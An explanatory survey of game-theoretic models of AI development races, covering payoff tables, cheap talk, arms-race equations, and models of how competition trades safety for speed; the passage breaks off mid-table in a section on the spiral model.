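# Game-theoretic models of escalation in AI races without communication channels

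## Races, games and missing channels

In an AI race, companies or states each try to build more capable artificial intelligence before their rivals do. Moving faster can mean less testing and other safety work, so the competitors may all prefer a slower race and still speed up. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers several explanations for this. Most of them depend on the rivals being unable to talk, see what the other side is doing, or make binding promises. A *channel* is any means of doing one of these things, and a race can lack one kind of channel while having the others.

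### Two developers and a table

Two AI developers, A and B, must each decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to hurry or to hold back until its safety work is finished. A *game* consists of the players, the strategies open to each, and a rule that gives every player a payoff for each combination of strategies. A *strategy* in this example is either "hurry" or "hold back"; in longer games it is a full plan of what to do in every situation. A *payoff* is a number for how much a player values an outcome, all things considered, so it can reflect money, safety or pride.

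The payoffs below come from *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2000), which reports a laboratory experiment with students. "Hold back" and "hurry" replace the economists' usual "cooperate" and "defect". Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 70, 70 | 10, 80 |
| A hurries | 80, 10 | 40, 40 |

If B holds back, A gets 80 by hurrying and 70 by holding back. If B hurries, A gets 40 by hurrying and only 10 by holding back. Hurrying is therefore A's *dominant strategy*, the best choice whatever the rival does, and the same is true for B. Both hurry and get 40, although both would get 70 if they held back. That outcome is the game's only *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. According to *The Work of John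 Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the mathematician Albert Tucker invented the prisoner's dilemma to make this point to an audience of psychologists at Stanford in 1950.

The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can bring down a stag together or catch rabbits alone.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 70, 70 | 10, 55 |
| A hurries | 55, 10 | 55, 55 |

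A developer in this game gains nothing by hurrying if its rival holds back, since hurrying brings 55 instead of 70. It hurries only if it fears that its rival will hurry too, because holding back alone brings 10. Both holding back and both hurrying are therefore equilibria. On these numbers, A should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 75% chance that B will do the same.

In chicken, the game of two drivers heading for each other, mutual haste is the worst outcome for both.

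| Chicken | B holds back | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 70, 70 | 50, 80 |
| A hurries | 80, 50 | 40, 40 |

Each player now wants to do the opposite of its rival. There are two equilibria in which one hurries and the other gives way, and nothing in the table determines which player gives way. A focal point, an outcome that stands out to both players, sometimes does. Without one, the natural prediction is an equilibrium in which each player randomises. With these payoffs each hurries half the time, so both hurry in one case out of four. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) analyses a chicken game between two countries that may mobilise for war, and concludes that improving the loser's payoff lowers the risk of war. Similarly, if the payoff of the player that gives way in the table above rises from 50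 to 60, each hurries only a third of the time, and the chance that both hurry falls from one in four to one in nine.

In all three tables, each developer knows what the other wants. John Harsanyi, who shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics, dropped that assumption. In his games, as Econlib explains, each player is one of several *types*, defined by the player's preferences and beliefs about the other players' types. Suppose A has the stag hunt payoffs but B may have those of the prisoner's dilemma, which would make B certain to hurry. If A thinks this more than 25% likely, A hurries too, and may end up racing a developer with the same preferences and beliefs as its own.

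### What each missing channel takes away

Most of the games in this field are non-cooperative, meaning that players cannot make enforceable agreements. Harsanyi, in the seminar that Kuhn and colleagues published, credits John Nash with distinguishing these from cooperative games, where players can. Enforcement works by changing the payoffs. Suppose A and B are in the prisoner's dilemma and sign a contract that fines any developer that hurries 35 points. Hurrying then earns 45 points against a rival that holds back and 5 against one that hurries, in each case less than holding back would earn, so the dilemma disappears. But someone has to notice a breach before the fine can be collected, so a binding agreement usually requires observation too.

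Observation alone does not change the best move in a prisoner's dilemma played once, because hurrying scores higher whatever the rival does. It matters when the same rivals meet repeatedly, because each can then respond to the other's last move. With the numbers above, a developer that breaks a mutual slowdown gains 10 points once and loses 30 in every later round in which the rival retaliates, which is a poor trade if it expects the contest to continue. Oye (1985), writing about relations between states in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, makes the ability to tell cooperation from defection one of the conditions for such reciprocity. If B cannot see that A has sped up, B cannot respond, so A has no reason to fear retaliation. Poor observation can also end a slowdown that both developers are keeping, because one may speed up after wrongly suspecting that the other has.

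Economists call non-binding messages that don't directly affect payoffs *cheap talk*. Without it, players lose a way to agree on which of several equilibria to play and a way to tell each other their types. Whether this leaves them worse off depends on the game.

A race can lack one of these channels but have the others. Two company heads may speak every week but be unable to check what the other's laboratory is training. Two states may watch each other's data centres closely but have no court that could enforce a treaty. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, likewise treats private information and the difficulty of making commitments as separate sources of failure.

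### What talk can do by itself

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives two tests for a message about what a player intends to do. The message is *self-committing* if, once the listener believes it, the speaker has a reason to carry it out. It is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. In the prisoner's dilemma, "I will hold back" fails both tests. A developer that has persuaded its rival still does better by hurrying, and it wants the rival to hold back whatever its own plans are. The rival would also hurry, even if it believed the message. The separate cells in the textbook story therefore don't affect the outcome. With these payoffs, the prisoners would act the same way if they could talk, unless one of them made a credible threat, which would change the payoffs.

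In the stag hunt the same message is self-committing, because if B believes that A will hold back, B holds back, and then A wants to as well. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that the message may still not be self-signalling. In the version of the game that Farrell and Rabin use to present his objection, a hunter after rabbits gets 8 if the other goes for the stag and 7 if both chase rabbits. Such a hunter wants the other to go for the stag and will say "stag" whatever he plans to do, so the word carries no information. Farrell and Rabin accept the force of this argument but suspect that talk would still help a good deal. The problem does not arise in Duffy and Feltovich's table, where a hasty player gets 55 whatever the other does and so gains nothing by misleading the other. An AI race probably looks more like Aumann's version, because a developer that means to hurry would much rather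 have a slow rival than a fast one.

Duffy and Feltovich tested these ideas on students, mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, who played each game for ten rounds with a new partner every round. In one condition, players knew nothing about their partners. In another, one player in each pair sent the other a non-binding message about their next move. In the third, one player saw the move the other had made against a different partner in the previous round.

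| Share of choices to hold back | No information | Talk | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 22% | 40% | 40% |
| Stag hunt | 61% | 84% | 76% |
| Chicken | 54% | 56% | 63% |

The stag hunt result roughly matches the theory. Pairs reached one of the two equilibria 51% of the time without information and 84% of the time with talk. In chicken, talk barely changed the share of players who held back, while observation raised it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the theory predicts that no one holds back, with or without messages, but about half of the players who promised to hold back did so. One possible reason, which Farrell and Rabin mention, is that people often behave as if they valued mutual cooperation for its own sake, which makes the game closer to a stag hunt for them. The experiment is decent evidence that words affect people even where the theory predicts no effect. The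 stakes were only a dollar a round at most, so it is weak evidence about a company with billions at stake.

### How the cost of a disaster changes the game

So it matters a great deal which payoff table describes an AI race, and people disagree about that. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) traces the case for racing towards artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across the board) to the belief that the players face a prisoner's dilemma, and disputes that belief. Verbal descriptions do not settle the question, because they seldom specify how each rival ranks the four outcomes. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, a test of how language models behave in dangerous strategic situations, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) treat capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, brinkmanship as chicken, and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. But when they had a language model match 1,612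 catalogued AI risks to six standard games, the 604 risks that involved real strategic interaction fitted three games each on average, partly because the instructions asked for generous matching.

If we add a disaster that would harm both developers equally to the earlier prisoner's dilemma table, the outcome can depend on a single number, *c*. This is the expected damage to each developer, or the probability of the disaster times the damage it would do to that developer.

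Suppose first that one hasty developer creates the whole danger and a second adds nothing to it. Then *c* is subtracted from every payoff except the 70 that each developer gets when both slow down. A lone hurrier gets 80 − *c*, its patient rival gets 10 − *c*, and two hurriers get 40 − *c* each. As long as *c* is below 10, hurrying remains dominant. Above 10, the game becomes a stag hunt. A lone hurrier now gets less than 70, so neither developer is tempted to break a mutual slowdown. But fear that the rival will hurry is still a reason to hurry, because holding back would not prevent the danger and 40 − *c* is always more than 10 − *c*.

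If the disaster can happen only when both developers are hasty, *c* is subtracted only from the two payoffs of 40. Each developer's best choices stay the same until *c* exceeds 30. Above that, mutual haste is worse for a developer than giving way, and the game becomes chicken.

| Expected cost *c* | One hasty developer is enough | Disaster needs both |
|---|---|---|
| below 10 | prisoner's dilemma | prisoner's dilemma |
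| 10 to 30 | stag hunt | prisoner's dilemma |
| above 30 | stag hunt | chicken |

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes the last of these steps in reverse. If a country prefers war to the humiliation of standing by while its rival mobilises, chicken turns into a prisoner's dilemma and both countries mobilise.

Each player's choice depends on how much harm it thinks a catastrophe would do, and rivals can disagree about this. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each with a threshold of perceived harm above which it would pause even if the other kept racing. When both are below their thresholds, both race, and the prisoner's dilemma is one case of this. But the frontrunner may also pause out of fear while the laggard, less afraid of losing control of the technology, takes the opportunity to race. The symmetric tables above cannot produce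 that result from a difference in fear, because they give both players the same *c*.

Mutual racing can look attractive when the risk is left out. In a single round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players earn 2 each and two safe players earn 1 each. Game theorists call this a *deadlock*, in which both sides prefer mutual racing to mutual safety. Over a whole race, however, unsafe players build up a risk of losing everything. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, and two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding that loss. Once the risk exceeds about 13%, the unsafe pair does worse overall, even though unsafe play still earns more in each round.

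### Races, arms races and escalation

In a race proper there is a prize for being first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the developer that deploys artificial general intelligence first a payoff of

(1 − *S*) · *π* · *V* − (1 − *π*) · *D* − *I*

where *V* is the value of the technology, *π* the probability that it behaves as intended, *S* the share of the market left for the runner-up, *D* the cost of a global catastrophe and *I* the money already invested. The model puts *S* close to zero. Whoever comes second therefore gets almost nothing, and since the catastrophe is global, coming second is no protection against *D* either.

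Smith (2020) points out in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that an arms race has no such finish line. Two hostile powers each build up weapons in response to the other's stock, and they can continue for decades without either winning. *Escalation* is the process in which each side's step provokes the next step from the other. It can happen in a race or an arms race, but neither requires it. For example, two companies may both be speeding up because chips have become cheaper.

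The simplest mathematical picture of escalation comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who began to put the causes of war into equations while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. Let *x* and *y* be the armaments of two nations. Their rates of change are

d*x*/d*t* = *k* · *y* − *a* · *x* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *l* · *x* − *b* · *y* + *h*

Here *k* and *l* measure how strongly each nation reacts to the other's arms, and *a* and *b* measure how much the burden of its own arms restrains it. The terms *g* and *h* represent each nation's standing grievances, and are negative for a contented nation. If *a* · *b* is greater than *k* · *l*, restraint outweighs reaction and armaments settle at a fixed level. If it is smaller, any departure from the balance point grows.

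If time is measured in years, two contented nations with *k* = *l* = 3, *a* = *b* = 2 and *g* = *h* = −10 have a balance point of 10 units of arms each. If both start at 9, they disarm. If both start at 11, they have about 13 after one year, 17 after two and 30 after three, although neither bears the other a grudge. Richardson thought that much of what people condemn as aggressive intent was really defensiveness, which is represented by *k* and *l* rather than *g* and *h*.

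As evidence, Richardson used the combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* reproduce the calculation, in which the yearly increase plotted against the total gives almost a straight line, with reaction exceeding fatigue by about 0.73 a year. The line rests on only four points, and Smith explains that even a perfect fit would prove little, because spending also grows exponentially when each country's own arms industry pushes it up, without any reaction to the rival. Later studies of military spending found only limited support for stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan from 1962 to 1997 were one of the better cases, but the relationship broke down at about the time both countries went nuclear.

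In Richardson's model, nations observe each other's arsenals perfectly and immediately, and they have no other channel. They also do not make choices, and Richardson said the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

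## How a race trades safety for speed

Richardson's equations leave out the risk of an accident. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race in which teams choose how careful to be, and a team that neglects safety to win may cause an accident that destroys the benefits of winning. Several later papers extend or dispute the model.

### A leader and a laggard

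Each team has a *capability*, which measures how fast it could go with no precautions, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. This probability depends only on the winner's safety level, since the other teams never finish.

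A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e* is the team's *enmity*, or how much worse it finds a rival's victory than its own. The team does not mind who wins when *e* is 0, and finds a rival's victory as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose A has a capability of 1.2, B has a capability of 1, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If both were fully safe, A would win and get 1, and B would get 0.5. But B can do better by lowering its safety to just under 0.8, because it then outscores A and can expect almost 0.8. So A has to give up some safety too if it wants to stay ahead. If A chooses safety level *s*, B can overtake it by going just below *s* − 0.2, and can then expect a payoff of about *s* − 0.2. If B lets A win, it can expect half of *s*. The two payoffs are equal when *s* is 0.4. Above that, B does better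 by overtaking, so A chooses 0.4, the safest level that keeps it in front. B chooses 0.2, which would let it win if A were any safer.

In general, the leader's safety level is

*s* = Δ / *e*

where Δ is its lead in capability. If the lead is larger than the enmity, the leader can afford to be fully safe. In the example the chance of a disaster is 60%, and each team expects only 40% of what it would get if both were fully safe. The teams know each other's capabilities perfectly, so a lack of information is not the problem. Talk would not help much either, because B would gain by breaking a promise to be fully safe. What they lack is a binding agreement.

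Such an agreement need not mention safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by every team to donate part of its winnings to good causes, which narrows the gap between winning and losing. Suppose the winner must donate half of the prize, and both A and B value donated money, whichever team donates it, at 60% of money they keep. In the example, this lowers the effective enmity from 0.5 to about 0.31 and raises A's safety level from 0.4 to 0.64. A's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.51, even after the donation, and B's rises from 0.2 to 0.35.

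### When ignorance is safer

Armstrong and colleagues then ask what happens when the teams know less. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, with every value equally likely. A large *μ* means that skill counts for more than corner-cutting, because dropping every precaution never adds more than 1 to a team's score. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

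| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 1, *μ* = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing, not even its own capability, cannot tell whether reducing safety will change the result. In the first row, going from 100% to 99% safety raises its chance of winning by half a percentage point. It also adds a one-percentage-point risk of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel, so the team stays fully safe. With *n* teams, the safety level in this condition is *μ* / (*e* · *n*), up to a maximum of 1.

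When each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take less care. A team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x* / (*e* · (*n* − 1) + 1), again up to 1. A weak team wins only if its rival is even weaker, so the winner is reckless only when both teams are weak. Doubling *μ* halves the chance that any one team is weak and quarters the chance that both are, so the risk falls from 33% to 8%.

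When everything is public, the danger comes from close races, however strong the two teams are. A leader that sees its rival just behind knows that a small cut in safety decides the result. Doubling *μ* only halves the chance of a close race, so the risk falls more slowly, from 42% to 23%.

Public knowledge is sometimes safer than private knowledge, though total ignorance is safest in every case. In the last row of the table, no team can have a capability above 0.5, so teams that know only their own capability all choose safety levels of a third or less. If capabilities are public, a team that is clearly ahead can see its lead and be more careful.

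Two teams that cannot observe each other may take fewer risks than two that can, which is an exception to the idea that a missing channel makes a race worse. There are still reasons to be cautious about recommending secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues note that it can get in the way of trust, and so of the agreements that would let the teams escape the race. The safest condition also requires that teams not know their own strength. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. But a company that builds each new model by enlarging the last one knows much more about where it stands.

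### How much a small lead is worth

In the original model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

exp(*m* · *k*₁) / (exp(*m* · *k*₁) + exp(*m* · *k*₂))

where *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race, or how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 77% of the time if *m* is 6, and almost always if *m* is 30. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns into that of Armstrong and colleagues.

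Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because a state gains more from each precaution it drops. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that when states know only their own capabilities, or no one's, the risk always rises with *m* unless the risk is zero. When capabilities are public, they prove only that the risk is higher in the most decisive race than in the least decisive one.

They also find that revealing capabilities has two opposite effects. States that learn they are far apart compete less, since the laggard has little hope of catching up and the leader has little to fear. States that learn they are close cut safety further. The second effect is larger only if the race is decisive enough. As luck plays a larger part, a small cut in safety no longer settles a close race, so close rivals quickly become more careful. Weak states that cannot see their rivals change their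 behaviour more slowly. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* is above 6 and less dangerous when it is below.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with four historical cases. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile programme but did not show its missiles, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States built quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Sputnik was a public demonstration by a close rival, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite within four months. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race. Argentina and Brazil, which were publicly known to be far behind the nuclear powers, did not join the race.

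These cases illustrate the argument but are weak tests of it. The missile case shows a state building more weapons, not building them less carefully. The evidence on decisiveness is similarly weak. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily and moving fast. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the change to greater decisiveness, but the United States had also entered the war by then.

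In the basic model, a loser's carelessness is harmless, but real AI developers may run dangerous tests long before anyone has won. In one extension, Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let the loser's safety level count as well. Each state's care then partly protects a prize that its rival may collect, so each takes less care. This can halve the safety level that each state chooses if both levels count equally, enmity is 1, and neither state knows its own or its rival's capability.

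### Why fear of extinction may not be enough

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) shows why a developer may keep taking risks even if it values its survival far more than winning. In this model, each player chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Beyond an unknown threshold, the technology kills everyone. The chance of a catastrophe depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions. If there is no catastrophe, looser restrictions make a player's technology stronger in the contest for the prize.

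A player that is more careful than its most reckless rival lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it loosens its restrictions until they are as loose as that rival's. All players therefore end up at the same level of caution, and the player that values victory most determines what that level can be.

Suppose two players each value the prize at a tenth of their survival, and the risk rises in proportion to how far they loosen the restrictions. The chance of a catastrophe in the best equilibrium is 7% if the contest is only mildly decisive, with Polborn's measure of decisiveness at 3, and 42% if that measure is 30. In the second case, each player has only an even chance of winning the prize if it survives, and is far worse off than if both had stayed safe. But if both start from a safe position, either player can greatly improve its odds of winning by loosening its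 restrictions slightly, which adds only a little risk. A single developer would take no risk, because it would win the prize anyway.

This makes the case for restraint harder to make than it was in the previous section's tables, where a large enough expected loss from disaster removed the temptation to break a mutual slowdown. Developers there could only hurry or hold back, so hurrying meant taking on the whole risk at once. In Polborn's model, players can add risk in small steps, and a decisive contest rewards each step.

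### Does the number of rivals matter?

Armstrong and colleagues find that adding teams makes the race more dangerous when all capabilities are public or when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can make the race safer. With enmity at 0.5 and *μ* at 5, their formula gives a 3% chance of disaster with two teams and about 1% with five, because five teams are less likely to all be weak.

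In Polborn's model, catastrophe is most likely with two rivals, as long as no player values the prize more than survival. Each extra competitor makes it less likely that a small increase in recklessness will decide the contest, while death is just as bad for a player no matter how many others die. In the more decisive example, increasing the number of players from two to five lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 42% to 32%.

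A year later, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from different assumptions. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and the technology is more likely to be disastrous when it arrives. The paper also finds that above a critical market size, firms still race even though the expected value of achieving artificial general intelligence has turned from positive to negative. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

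The same cutoff in the number of firms determines how limits on computing power would affect safety. Giving every firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the risk of disaster depends on which side of the cutoff the number of firms falls. With few firms, extra resources can make the technology safer, because developers spend some of them on safety. In that case, a limit on chips could slow the race but make the resulting technology more dangerous. So none of these models supports a general rule about the best number of competitors, which depends on whether a new entrant brings its own resources and on whether the danger comes from the winner, the most reckless firm or all of the firms together.

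### How large the effect might be

The models so far show the direction of each factor's effect, using numbers chosen for convenience. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate the size of the racing effect. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making their AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but faster progress leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at one lab ruins all three.

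| | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan explains the difference by asking how much safety a lab demands in return for one more month of delay. The *hazard* is the rate at which a disaster arrives, given that none has happened yet. A racing lab accepts the delay only if it lowers the hazard, added up over the whole period, by at least

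*N* · *r* + *κ* · (*N* − 1) · *π*

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* the monthly rate at which they discount the future, *κ* the decisiveness of the contest, and *π* the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. Under a common rule, the labs would accept the delay for *r* alone, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month. A racing lab counts only its own third of the hazard that its speed adds, which raises the figure it demands to 0.75%. The contest for the prize adds another 7.5 points, so the lab demands about 8.3% in total.

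The contest and the labs' failure to count the whole hazard from their own research multiply each other's effect on risk, so the share due to the contest depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first eliminates 91% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. If labs first start counting the whole hazard, removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the difference. The average of the two shares is 65%, and it falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

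The figures of 18 months and 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the value of *κ* that makes the labs spend half of their computing power on capability research, so the model is not evidence that labs race this fast. If they do, and the danger is this great, the model shows that impatience and indifference to the harm done to other labs are too weak to explain their speed. The common rule in the table is close to a complete halt. If it could delay the technology by no more than 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%.

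Gan's result for one cautious lab depends less on such a drastic rule. If one of the three slows to the coordinated pace, the others reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would bring. If the cautious lab instead limits itself to 5% or 10% of computing power, it achieves 28% to 30% of what the same limit would achieve if it bound everyone.

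Gan finds that if every lab immediately published all its capability findings, the labs would slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, find that learning how far a rival has got can intensify a race. The results differ because full publication also shares the rival's discoveries, which removes the lead the labs are competing for. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, so some of the contest would remain.

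### Short races and long ones

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, study how the length of the race affects the choice between safety and speed. Two developers compete over multiple rounds and play SAFE or UNSAFE in each. Playing SAFE reduces a developer's payoff. Playing UNSAFE makes a developer *s* times as fast, where *s* now stands for speed, but a developer that plays it in every round loses everything with probability *p*. Each round offers a small benefit, and the race ends with a large prize. The developers belong to a population in which strategies with higher payoffs attract more imitators, and they do not calculate an equilibrium.

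In a short race the final prize outweighs everything else, and the result depends on two thresholds for *p*. Two unsafe developers finish *s* times as fast as two safe ones, so they do worse on average than the safe pair only if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But safe play spreads through the population only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). The 3 appears because an unsafe developer facing an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals wins three times as much of the prize as a safe developer would, and wins it sooner. The unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, while the safe developer gets half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one.

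If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast, the risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between these thresholds, developers would be better off if they all developed safely, but unsafe development takes over. Above 78%, the risk is high enough that developers choose safety without regulation. Han and colleagues conclude that below 33%, unsafe development is better for everyone and regulation could do harm. But they measure welfare as the average payoff among developers, which leaves out people outside the race who would suffer from an accident.

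In a long race, the benefits of each round matter more than the distant prize, so safe strategies can dominate at levels of risk, such as 60%, where unsafe ones would dominate a short race. Believing that the finish line is near can therefore make a race more dangerous, even if the technology has not changed.

### One choice and no reply

Han and colleagues' model includes developers that start out safe and then copy their rival's last move. Copying makes little difference in a short race, where a rival that pulls ahead may win before retaliation hurts it much. In a long race with little outside monitoring, copying withstands unsafe play better than unconditional safety does.

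Most of the other models do not allow such a reply. Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model and states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model choose a safety level once, and Gan's labs keep the same research share throughout. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that their equilibrium could be the end point of a gradual process in which each team lowers its safety a little in response to the others, but they do not model the process. Players in these models cannot reward a rival for slowing down or punish it for speeding up. Information about capabilities can affect only their initial choice, so the finding that ignorance is safer does not account for what may be the main use of observing a rival, which is deciding whether to reward or punish it.

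Letting players see earlier moves can change the result. Complete recklessness is always one of the equilibria in Polborn's model, because holding back protects nobody once a rival has dropped all its restrictions. Polborn notes that if the players moved one after another, they could avoid this outcome, and only the best equilibrium would remain. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competing firms sometimes deploy too early to gain a first-mover advantage, and sometimes wait so that they can learn from the risks a rival takes.

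## How private fears grow into an arms race

In the previous section's races, every competitor gains by getting ahead. But rivals that both prefer mutual restraint can also end up in an arms race if each fears that the other is arming. When a state buys weapons for defence, its neighbour feels less safe and may buy weapons in response. Political scientists call this the *security dilemma*. In the *spiral model*, some arms races and wars result from this dilemma.

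The political scientist Robert Jervis, who set out the spiral model in the 1970s, described the problem as a stag hunt. But two governments that know they are in a stag hunt have no obvious reason to arm. Jervis's explanation was that spirals happen partly because leaders do not understand them. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that leaders can also be caught in a spiral they understand perfectly.

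### A small chance of a hostile rival

Two players decide at the same moment whether to arm. They cannot talk, see each other's choice or make a binding agreement. Arming costs a player *c*, which can include political and moral costs as well as money. A player that arms alone gains *g*, and a player caught unarmed loses *d*. These are A's payoffs:

| | B arms | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A arms | −*c* | *g* − *c* |
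| A holds back | −*d* | 0 |

Each player's cost is its type, and only the player itself knows it. A player with a cost below *g* arms whatever its rival does. All the others like mutual restraint best, but would arm if they were sure that the rival was arming, because *d* is larger than any possible cost. If *p* is the chance that the rival arms, a player arms when

*c* < (1 − *p*) · *g* + *p* · *d*

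Suppose costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, *g* is 0.05 and *d* is 1.2. Then 5% of players always arm. In about 90% of pairs, neither player is one of them, and both would be happiest if nobody armed.

A player with a cost of 0.08 would hold back against a rival that was certain to do the same. But there is at least a 5% chance that the rival arms, and at that risk arming is the better choice for anyone with a cost below 0.1075. So at least 10.8% of players arm. Knowing this, players with costs up to 0.174 arm too, and the share continues to grow:

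5% → 10.8% → 17.4% → 25.0% → 33.7% → 43.8% → 55.3% → 68.6% → 83.9% → 100%

Every player can reason through these steps before choosing, so all players arm immediately, even those for whom arming is almost as bad as being caught unarmed. Making hostile players rarer does not prevent this. If only 0.01% of players always arm, the reasoning takes 42 steps instead of 10, but all players still arm.

Baliga and Sjöström call the requirement for this result the *multiplier condition*. Let *F*(*c*) be the share of players whose cost is below *c*. The condition is that

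*F*(*c*) · *d* ≥ *c*

for every possible cost. The left side is what a player with cost *c* can expect to lose by holding back if everyone with a lower cost arms. If that is always at least as much as the cost of arming, each player in turn has a reason to join, and the chain never runs out of recruits. An arms race is then certain, and it is the game's only equilibrium, for any *g* above zero.

### What stops the chain

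The chain stops if too few players have low costs. Suppose the share of players with a cost below *c* is *c*² instead of *c*, with the same *g* and *d*. Then 0.25% of players always arm, and the chain stops when 0.28% arm. Everyone arming is still an equilibrium, but there is also one in which almost nobody arms.

This explains why an earlier model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd did not produce the same contagion. Kydd's states are either greedy or seeking security, with nothing in between. If 5% of players always arm and the rest have a cost of 0.5, the rest would arm only if they thought the risk of their rival arming was above 39%. A few greedy states therefore don't frighten the others into arming. In Kydd's model, a state's weapons matter because its rival can infer something about its motives from them before either decides whether to attack.

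The chain also depends on neither player knowing the other's cost. If B's cost became public and was above 0.11, there would be an equilibrium in which B didn't arm and A armed only if it was one of the 5%. With the numbers above, neither player would arm in about 85% of cases. Armstrong and colleagues found that revealing capabilities can make a race more dangerous, but in this model revealing even one side's motives can be enough to prevent the race.

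States can also build up weapons when they have no doubts about each other's motives. *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) models two states that know each other's motives and know that either would attack if it got far enough ahead. They build until one unanswered round of building would no longer make an attack succeed. Each state builds once if an attacker needs three times the defender's weapons, but eleven times if an attacker needs only 1.1 times as many. An arms build-up alone is therefore not evidence of a spiral of mistrust.

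### How talk can prevent the race

Baliga and Sjöström then let the players exchange messages before they choose. The messages are cheap talk, so Aumann's objection in the stag hunt applies, because every player has a reason to sound peaceful whatever it plans to do. If hostile players were supposed to say "Hawk" and peaceful players "Dove", the hostile players would say "Dove" too unless the messages made no difference. Baliga and Sjöström prove that an arms race would still be certain under such a simple division.

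But they find another equilibrium, with three groups of players. With the numbers used above, the groups are:

| Group | Cost of arming | Share | Message | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | below 0.21 | 21% | Dove | arms |
| Fairly tough | 0.21 to 0.36 | 15% | Hawk | holds back only if the rival also said Hawk |
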